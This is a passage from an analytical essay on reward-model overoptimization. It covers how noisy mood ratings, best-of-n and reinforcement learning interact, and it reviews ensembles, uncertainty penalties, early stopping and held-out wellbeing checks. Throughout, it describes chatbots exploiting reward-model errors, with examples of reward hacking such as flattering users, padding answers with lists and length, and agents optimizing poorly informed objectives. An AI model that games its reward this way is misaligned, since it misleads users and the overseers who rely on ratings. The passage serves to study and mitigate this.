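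The best-of-n gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its location.) The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 replies, and the gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of gold reward. Losing all of it would take 25 nats, or the best of about 200 billion replies. Best-of-n can therefore overshoot the peak, but it is unlikely to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

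These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 replies by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55. A company that looked at only a few prompts could easily misjudge where the peak is.

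A limit in nats that suits one method also doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to pass it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Increasing the chatbot's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

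### Why noise alone does not bend the curve

Under the normal model, raising the average score by s standard deviations takes at least s²/2 nats, so s = √2·d at best. The score then rises by √(2/ρ)·d and the true effect by √(2ρ)·d, both in standard deviations of the true effect. At a reliability (ρ) of 0.6, the slopes are 1.83 for the score and 1.10 for the true effect. Because both gains are linear in d, random error of this kind lowers α and leaves β at zero.

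Gao and colleagues interpret their curves in the same way. Their proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, and they treat the gap between that slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces replies unlike any the proxy was trained on. Consistent with this, β fell steadily as they made the proxies larger.

The distinction has a practical consequence. Suppose a company covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward under reinforcement learning is

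k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra stages add βd log k, which offsets part of the bend, but they leave α unchanged. By this calculation, they have no effect on regressional Goodhart.

The labels in these experiments contained no noise, because they always marked the reply with the higher gold-model score as the better one. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random in line with the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they used the error-free labels. Any regressional Goodhart in their curves therefore came from the proxies' own errors, which limited data and small models can cause even when every label is right.

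Even with perfect labels, the proxy reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, so the models needed more data rather than more passes over the same data. Larger reward models needed almost as many comparisons before they began to improve.

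### What noise does to the slope

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the start of such a curve for any proxy. Write J for a reply's quality according to people and r for its proxy score. For small amounts of optimization,

gain ≈ A·√KL + B·KL, with A = √2 · Cov(J, r) / σ_r

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Independent noise in r does not change the covariance but raises σ_r, the standard deviation of the scores. If r equals J plus such noise, A is √(2ρ) standard deviations of J, as in the normal model.

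Reliability is the wrong number to use when the errors in r correlate with quality, positively or negatively, because they then change the covariance too. Choi and colleagues tested this on datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They used one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others' as the true quality. They estimated A and B on 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At 0.10 nats, the typical prediction error was 4% to 10% of the average gain. A forecast that used only the variances, assuming the errors in r were independent of quality, was off by 6% for stories, 41% for summaries and 73% for translations.

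These are real human ratings, so they are better evidence about A than any experiment with a gold model. But 0.10 nats is very little optimization, since even picking the better of two replies takes 0.19. And "quality" here is measured by other people's ratings, so a bias that all the raters shared would not show up. Choi and colleagues also trained a chatbot on preferences and scored it with a separate reward model. The chatbot improved only about half as much as it would have under ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence.

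The effect of noise on the peak depends on where the noise enters. Suppose a company has every candidate reply rated afresh and weights each one by exp(t × score). The noise then multiplies the weights by random factors unrelated to the replies. At the same t, users get replies that are on average as good as they would be with noise-free scores, but much of the selection only favors lucky ratings. If the scores are normally distributed and noise makes up three quarters of their variance, reaching the same quality takes four times as many nats as it would without noise. If some other flaw in the score produces a peak, fresh noise means it takes more nats to reach that peak, but the peak is just as high.

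Noise in a reward model's training data is worse, because the model repeats the resulting errors every time it scores a reply. This lowers α. If α halves and β stays the same, the peak falls to a quarter of its height and occurs at a quarter of the KL divergence. In practice β may rise as well. When Gao and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, the gold reward fell and the gap between it and the proxy score grew.

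### A joint law for data and optimization

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues approached the question through the best achievable gain instead. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they found that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so a company with little data gains nothing from a larger KL budget, and more data doesn't help if the company keeps its chatbot close to the original.

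The law rests on two upper bounds. Both assume that the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. The bound from the KL budget uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times a reply's reward above the average. For the original chatbot, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

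gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right side equals σ√(2K), the limit given earlier.

The bound from the data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the company has learned nothing about any others, which it can only expect to be average. Only some of the compared replies are suitable answers to a new prompt. If each is suitable with probability p, about 2pM remain. Even a company that knew the exact reward of every one could do no better than to pick the best. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives

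gain ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

The probability p roughly measures how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. The table below shows the ceiling for two values of p.

| Comparisons | KL at which data become the limit, p = 1 | Ceiling in standard deviations, p = 1 | KL at which data become the limit, p = 0.01 | Ceiling in standard deviations, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
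| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.69 | 6.4 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16 | 8.7 | 4.17 |

With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%, and doubling the ceiling would take about 650 trillion comparisons. With p = 0.01, the same hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by 45%, so more data helps more when little carries over between prompts.

Aouad and colleagues use a tournament to prove that a company can get reasonably close to these ceilings. They pick about √(2M) replies and compare every pair once, which ranks them all and uses up the M comparisons. For a new prompt, they draw a random set of the suitable replies, no larger than the KL budget allows, and choose the highest-ranked. The logarithm of the number of replies is about half that of 2M, so for large datasets the tournament achieves at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the ceiling. They conclude that K should grow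 in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each prompt. They then generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

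For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. A curve based on √M explained 80%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The evidence that extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns is strong. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M only for the larger proxies.

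The fitted curves also had a free intercept, so the experiment tested the shape of the growth and not the height of the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find each peak. A company that trains on wellbeing ratings has no gold reward, so it could miss the peak and do worse than these results.

### Why noisy labels need more data

Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels, drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.24 by the earlier conversion. The same law still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, though log M explained slightly more for the smallest proxy.

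Noise doesn't change either ceiling, because the proofs already allow for a company that knows the exact reward of every reply it compares. It does affect how close a company can get to either one. The gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee includes a constant that depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of true rewards. For any fixed amount of noise, a large enough tournament gets arbitrarily close to the noise-free result, but the tournament may have to be very large.

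Suppose each label in the tournament records which of two replies got the higher rating. At a reliability of 0.24, a reply one standard deviation better than average wins about 64% of its comparisons. At 0.01, it wins about 53%. A reply's share of wins over m comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√m. For real differences to account for half the variance in these shares, each reply needs about a dozen comparisons at a reliability of 0.24 and about 310 at 0.01. With fewer, the ranking is mostly luck. The whole tournament therefore takes about 80 comparisons at the higher reliability and 49,000 at the lower.

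Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a more general rule for training directly on preferences. If each label is flipped with probability ε, their method needs roughly

1/(1 − 2ε)²

times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. As shown earlier, flips weaken every preference by the factor 1 − 2ε, but they leave the sampling error about the same. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, making up for the weaker signal takes the square of that factor. At 33.6%, the rule gives about 9 times as many comparisons. At 47%, the error rate for a reliability of 0.01, it gives about 250.

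The rule assumes a simple type of model and a known flip rate that is the same for every pair. Rating errors cluster on close pairs, where they do less harm, so the rule probably overstates the damage somewhat. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Training with a reward model and reinforcement learning produced an average score of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with 40% of the labels flipped. By the rule, the 10,000 noisy comparisons were equivalent to only 400 clean ones.

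### Plateau or collapse

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a company that optimizes too hard wastes effort but does no harm, because replies that the data don't cover are on average as good as any others. But in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar selection problem for very capable AI agents that pursue a fixed objective in the world. Nearly all the outcomes such an agent could bring about are far worse than what happens if it does nothing useful, so an agent that maximizes a poorly informed objective does worse than one that acts at random.

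Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. Let q be the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The objective needs at least D/q bits, where D measures how far the required level of safety lies above what optimizing an arbitrary objective would achieve. Suppose the required level is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01, and q is one in a million. D is then 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

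A clean comparison provides at most 1 bit. A label that is wrong 47% of the time provides at most about 0.003 bits, so the same objective would need roughly 800 million such labels. The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or only about a group of similar ones. Preferences about chatbot replies generalize much better than that, so the figure illustrates how noise increases the number of labels needed and is not an estimate for a chatbot.

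Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits of information are available, some objective containing that much information does better than no information at all, if it is optimized gently enough. The proof doesn't show how to find out how much to optimize.

The model that better fits a chatbot depends on how the company optimizes it. Best-of-n picks from replies that the original chatbot would sometimes write, and most of these are tolerable, so a plateau or a mild decline is more likely. Reinforcement learning can reach text that the original chatbot would almost never have written, where little protects users if the reward model is wrong.

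### A worked budget for mood ratings

We can use these results to roughly estimate how much optimization a set of mood ratings could support. Every number below is an assumption, chosen to match earlier examples where possible.

- Data: the company has 2 million mood ratings from different users. It assigned the replies at random and can form 1 million comparisons between replies to similar messages.
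- Noise: the reply accounts for 1% of the variance in a rating, so 47% of the comparisons point the wrong way.
- Conversion: noise reduces the value of the data by the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)². At the unrounded error rate of 46.8%, this is 246.
- Carry-over: 1% of the compared replies would suit any given new message, so p = 0.01.
- Scale: ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the true effects of replies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Both are normal.
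- Bias: the ratings contain no systematic error.

The million comparisons are equivalent to about 4,070 clean ones, so the data ceiling is log(1 + 2 × 0.01 × 4,070), or 4.4 nats. Optimizing beyond that, which is roughly equivalent to picking the best of 220 replies, would bring no further gain. The gain at the ceiling is at most √(2 × 4.4), or 2.97 standard deviations of true effect, which is 0.30 points on the mood slider.

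| Reply's share of variance | Wrong labels | Clean comparisons that 1 million are worth | Useful KL, in nats | Roughly the best of | Largest gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 34% | 106,000 | 7.7 | 5,800 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 47% | 4,070 | 4.4 | 220 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 49% | 405 | 2.2 | 24 | 0.07 |

The top row is closer to what a company might see if users rated the reply itself instead of their mood. A gain of 1.9 points would then measure a better opinion of the reply, not an equal improvement in how users felt. The bottom row may be the most realistic for mood ratings, since a single reply probably explains less than 1% of their variance. Its 405 clean comparisons are well below the 2,000 or so that the proxies of Gao and colleagues needed before they learned much. A company with such ratings would be optimizing almost entirely for error and would do better to leave them out of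 training.

Even in the middle row, 4,070 is only about twice that threshold, so the reward model would probably be poor, and the gain would be well below the ceiling. If the model's scores correlated at 0.3 with the true effects, the gain from 4.4 nats of optimization would be at most 0.09 points. The company would need about 22 million noisy comparisons, or 44 million ratings, to match the 90,000 clean comparisons behind the main curves of Gao and colleagues.

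The estimate is most sensitive to the noise and to p, which nobody has measured for conversations about wellbeing. If every compared reply were relevant to every message, the useful KL would rise to 9.0 nats and the largest gain to 0.42 points. With p still at 0.01, ten times as many ratings would raise the largest gain only from 0.30 to 0.37 points. Using the number of clean comparisons to calculate the ceiling is also a shortcut. The limit Aouad and colleagues prove applies to the full million comparisons and comes to 0.45 points, but a company with labels this noisy is unlikely to get near it.

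The assumption of no systematic error matters more than any of these. If replies' long-run average ratings were unrelated to their true effects, the covariance in the formula for A would be zero, and the gain would be zero at any KL. If the relation were negative, the best KL budget would be zero, however many ratings the company had.

### Why there is no such curve for real wellbeing

No published study appears to have measured how people's wellbeing changes as a chatbot is optimized harder against their ratings. Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human raters because, they said, the cost of human preference data had kept researchers from measuring overoptimization carefully. Preferences take only minutes to collect, whereas measuring wellbeing at each level of optimization requires a group of people to use one version of the chatbot for weeks.

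The closest existing work is Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of cold and warm chatbots, which found no measurable difference in emotional health. People liked a moderately warm version most, and the warmest one put them off. But the researchers set the warmth directly instead of optimizing against ratings, so the trial can't show where such optimization would have led.

The trial's margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 25 times as many people, or about 50,000. To find a peak, a company would also have to tell neighbouring points on the curve apart. Suppose it tested six levels of optimization, with neighbouring levels differing by 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing, and adjusting for wellbeing at the start removed three quarters of the variance, which is about what the margin in the trial by Kirk and colleagues implies. An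 80% chance of detecting each difference would then take about 9,800 people per level, or 59,000 in total. A company with millions of users could run such a trial, but the result would apply only to the chatbot, reward model and users that it tested.

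## Ways to reduce the loss and their limits

Few companies could run a 59,000-person trial each time they change a reward model, but there are cheaper ways to reduce the loss from error. Asking better questions or averaging several reward models reduces random error but does not remove any bias in the ratings. Limiting optimization reduces the damage from both kinds of error without correcting either. To detect a bias, a company needs a second measure that doesn't share it.

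### Better measurement

With the invented variance shares from earlier, asking five questions instead of one shrinks only the leftover error, from 25% of the original variance to about 5%. Comparing each rating with the same user's usual level removes the 60% that comes from differences between users.

| Measurement | Reliability for comparing replies across users | Clean comparisons that 1 million are worth |
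|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.010 | 4,070 |
| Five questions | 0.013 | 5,090 |
| One question, minus the user's usual level | 0.025 | 10,200 |
| Five questions, minus the user's usual level | 0.050 | 20,600 |

Extra questions do much more for comparing users, as the Spearman–Brown formula shows. For comparing replies, the personal baseline helps more.

A baseline requires check-ins on several earlier occasions, so new users don't have one. The average of ten check-ins still contains some noise, which lowers the reliability in the third row from 0.025 to 0.023. A baseline also doesn't solve the helpline problem, because people who get a helpline number are usually below their own normal level that evening. Several check-ins after the same reply would average out the evening's mood, but only if the reply's effect lasts that long.

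Longer questionnaires also get fewer responses. If five questions halve the number of users who respond, the figure in the last row drops to about 10,300 clean comparisons, no better than one question with a baseline. The users who still answer may also differ from those who give up, which would add systematic error.

### Discarding doubtful labels

Developers can clean existing data without asking users to do anything more. Pan and colleagues do this while training a reward model. At each step, their method pairs recorded ratings with the model's predictions for replies of similar meaning and drops the pairs that disagree most. They tested it on HelpSteer after reversing some of the training labels. The mean squared error on unaltered test labels was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best rival methods.

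The method works best when the share of comparisons it drops roughly equals the share with wrong labels, so the company has to estimate that share first. It also requires wrong labels to stand out, which they hardly do when 47% of comparisons point the wrong way.

The method could make matters worse if the errors are systematic. If most users overrate flattery, their labels agree, and the labels from the few users who preferred honest advice look like mistakes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when noise resembles a real pattern.

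### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. Averaging their scores removes errors that differ between the models. If each of k models has error variance σ², and any two models' errors correlate at c, the error variance of their average is

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/k]

With c = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance by 40%, and no number of models could reduce it by more than half.

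In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five proxy reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. The proxies, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments, learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers ran the experiments once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

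They combined the five scores in three ways: the plain average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than that of single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined under the plain average but not under the other two, more cautious methods.

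These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary. Win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices higher than a single model's for about 58% of prompts. This improvement is useful but smaller than "75%" makes it sound.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and its final gold reward was noticeably lower.

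Coste and colleagues also tested ensembles with 35% of the labels reversed, using the 0.01 penalty in reinforcement learning. They report that ensembles still improved performance and limited overoptimization, but they don't quantify the improvement. By the earlier conversion, 35% wrong labels correspond to a reliability of about 0.21. Mood ratings could be much noisier than that, and it isn't known whether ensembles would still help if they were.

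Models trained on the same labels can share the errors in those labels. If the 400 users who got a proverb happened to be cheerful, all five models may overrate proverbs, and their agreement will make the error look like a reliable estimate. Training each model on a different fifth of the data would expose the problem, because only some of the five groups of users would have been unusually cheerful. But Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because training on less data made the models worse.

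The experiment also favoured ensembles because the gold model was used both to generate the labels and to score the results, so the labels contained random flips but no bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

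Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked best. In a test on summarizing online posts, a larger reward model judged how often best-of-n beat the unoptimized chatbot. The win rate was 85.3% with a typical single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately.

But in reinforcement learning, even the best ensembles did not prevent some bad habits. When the chatbot was trained to be a helpful assistant, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, although they made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All five models scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, where a warning would be most useful, the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so disagree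 least.

Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. An overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, in which the members share one large network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights. These members are likely to share more of their errors than separately pretrained ones. The number of members matters less, since Coste and colleagues found little benefit beyond four or five.

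### Scoring replies by a lower estimate

The cautious scores in these experiments follow a principle called pessimism, which is to subtract a penalty from each reply's score in proportion to its uncertainty:

cautious score = estimated score − λ × uncertainty

Penalizing uncertainty goes further than shrinkage, which pulls a reply's perfect record from five ratings toward the average but doesn't mark the reply down for being uncertain. If the company has the right prior, shrinkage already picks the reply with the highest expected true effect, so a penalty can only lower the expected gain. The penalty is worth using if the company doubts its prior, or if a harmful reply would hurt a user in crisis more than a very good one would help them.

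Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty by how unfamiliar a reply is. They train a small network on typical replies to predict the reward model's internal activations. The prediction is usually poor for an unusual reply, and the size of the error becomes the penalty. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the reply.

The tests used reasoning problems with known answers. For grade-school maths, best-of-n with the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty added, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On a much harder set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell to 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty added, and only 22.1% with the penalty alone, so a company does better to ignore a reward model this bad.

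However, the penalty depends on how unfamiliar a reply is, which is different from how noisy its ratings are. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably in part because it ignored the required format. A conversation about a bad day has no required format. The most common flattering reply would look familiar and escape the penalty, while unusually good advice might be penalized.

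### Stopping early

Early stopping protects against problems the normal model leaves out, such as heavy-tailed error and replies unlike the training data. But if a company stops early when it doesn't need to, it gives up some real improvement.

It is hard to know how large n should be. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs one sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1, then weights the true scores by the best-of-n density given earlier, n·uⁿ⁻¹, to estimate the average true score for any n. The company then looks for the n at which that average stops rising.

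In a simulated example, the proxy judged 95% of replies correctly but ranked the top 5% in reverse. Replacing strict best-of-n with a softer random choice among the candidates, tuned by the same method, raised the true reward by about 10% with around 50 or more candidates. Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies on labels with 25% noise, and there was usually a good point at which to stop optimizing. When a proxy was at odds with the gold reward throughout, it was best not to optimize at all.

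There are no true scores for wellbeing, and noisy ones make the stopping point hard to find. In the budget worked out earlier, with a reward model whose scores correlate at 0.3 with true effects, the best of 220 replies gains about 0.083 points and the best of 100 gains about 0.075. A sample of 100,000 fresh mood ratings could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.04 points, half of the whole gain. The company would need about 2.7 million ratings to detect the actual difference of about 0.008 points. The main reason to look for the stopping point anyway is that the company could notice a severe collapse with far fewer ratings.

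### What a correlation can guarantee

A KL limit keeps the chatbot near its starting point, but how near is near enough? Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive an answer from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured on the original chatbot's replies. Put both on a scale with mean zero and standard deviation one, and call them P and T. P then splits into a part that follows T and a remainder E, which is uncorrelated with T and also has a standard deviation of one:

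P = r·T + √(1 − r²)·E

Optimization can raise P through either part. How much it can raise the average of E depends on how far the replies' probabilities have changed. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the original chatbot's replies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of E can rise by at most √χ², so

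gain in T ≥ [gain in P − √(1 − r²)·√χ²] / r

The inequality holds for any kind of error, including heavy-tailed error and error that depends on the true effect, but its guarantee is pessimistic. For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). At a reliability of 0.6 and with no bias, r is 0.77, and choosing the best of four normally distributed scores guarantees a gain of 0.40 standard deviations, half of what the normal model predicts. With 20 candidates, the inequality no longer guarantees any gain. At a reliability of 0.01, it doesn't guarantee a gain even from choosing the better of two replies.

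*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by computing the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and trains against that worst case. The paper's formula raises the guarantee for best-of-four from 0.40 to 0.50, but at a reliability of 0.01 it still guarantees nothing for best-of-two.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing √χ² instead of the KL divergence, because √χ² grows much faster when rare replies become common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, the chatbot gave one-in-a-billion replies 1% of the time. Its KL divergence was only about 0.16 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000.

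The KL and chi-squared penalties gave similar results in their chatbot experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The original chatbot scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalty scores are for the best penalty weight, chosen using the true reward, which a company training on wellbeing ratings would not have.

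The company wouldn't know r either. The reliability ρ only gives an upper limit, because r cannot exceed √ρ. If users consistently overrate less helpful replies, r could be zero or negative, and the theorem wouldn't apply because it requires a positive r.

### Keeping one measure out of training

A company can train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use a wellbeing scale only to check the result. Training cannot exploit errors in a measure that is never part of the reward, so if thumbs ratings improve but wellbeing scores do not, that is a warning that training may be exploiting errors in the thumbs ratings.

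The reserved measure must have different errors from the training signal. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their chatbots with two language models, only one of which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The other detected more reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the win rates it gave the chatbot fell as the chatbot moved further from the original. Asking new users for the same kind of rating, as in the fresh-rating test, exposes ratings that were high by chance but not a preference for flattery that new users share.

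Each use of the measure to choose between chatbots also weakens it as a check. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions and estimates users' wellbeing for each with a standard error of 0.025 standard deviations, roughly the precision of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The version with the highest estimate will seem about 0.05 standard deviations better than average through luck alone. The company then needs a new group of users to find out how good that version is.

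The main drawback of a held-out measure is that it requires a trial. It therefore suits a few large decisions, such as whether to release a new chatbot, but is of little use for guiding thousands of training steps.

### A mode that aims at long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode that would use delayed measures more ambitiously. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed with the user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

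One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, and it would get a good rating every time. After several weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, but no rating of a single reply would reflect that harm.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals for this mode, in order of cost:

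- Markers in a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. These are plentiful, but researchers would have to check that they predict outcomes that matter.
- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. It would supply a score at every step, but it has to learn from outcomes that someone has measured.
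- Direct comparisons of whole conversations by their results, such as less regret. These avoid the question of which reply deserved the credit, but the outcomes take time to collect.

Critics could object that collecting follow-ups at scale would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues answer that the data should be minimal and users should have to opt in. They also respond to the objection that follow-ups are too noisy to train on, arguing that companies already optimize for unaudited engagement.

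That reply doesn't address the noise, because a new target can be too unreliable to train on even if the existing one is poor. Anderson and colleagues don't estimate the noise or set a standard for when a follow-up counts as validated.

Their proposal to use follow-ups for evaluation first and training later is a better answer than the reply itself, because follow-ups could be useful for evaluation long before they are useful for training. If 50,000 users of the mode each completed one follow-up, half after using one version of the chatbot and half after using another, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.025 standard deviations between the versions. Judging single chatbot replies from the same answers would take far more data. If 200 replies together explain 1% of the variance in a follow-up score, the company would need about 20,000 follow-ups per reply to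 reach a reliability of 0.50.

Evaluation is also less intrusive than training. To compare two versions, the company only has to record which version each person used and how they answered, whereas training requires linking the answers to what people wrote.

Predicting outcomes from partial conversations would make outcome data less sparse but not less noisy. A model trained on too few follow-ups would repeat the chance errors in that data in every conversation it scored. Follow-ups can also miss the users who matter most, those the chatbot harmed, if they have stopped using it or don't reply.

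### Many prompt ratings or fewer delayed ones

Ratings given soon after a chat are plentiful but biased, while delayed ratings are closer to the goal but rarer and noisier. Under the normal model, a company that picks the reply style with the highest average rating gets a fraction q√ρ of the gain it would get if it knew each style's true effect on later wellbeing. Here ρ is the reliability of the average rating, and q is the correlation between a style's long-run average rating and that true effect. The more useful kind of rating is therefore the one with the higher q√ρ.

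The table assumes that the style explains 1% of the variance in prompt ratings and 0.1% in delayed ones, and that the company assigns styles to users at random. The values of q are invented.

| Measure | Answers per style | q | Reliability of the average | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 30% |
| Prompt | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Delayed | 100 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 27% |
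| Delayed | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Delayed | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 86% |

With 100 delayed answers per style, the two measures are about equally good. Each additional delayed answer helps, while a hundred times as many prompt ratings add almost nothing. If q for prompt ratings were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the company would need about 1,500 delayed answers per style to make them the better choice. If q were negative, as it might be where flattery wins high ratings and does lasting harm, even 100 delayed answers would be better than any number of prompt ones.

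A company could combine the two by using follow-ups to estimate how far prompt ratings overrate a few broad habits, such as agreeing with the user, and subtracting that amount from the ratings before training on them. It would need only a handful of estimates, each from a trial with several thousand people per group, instead of a delayed score for every reply. The correction would cover only the habits the company had tested, so training would still favour any other habit that users overrate.
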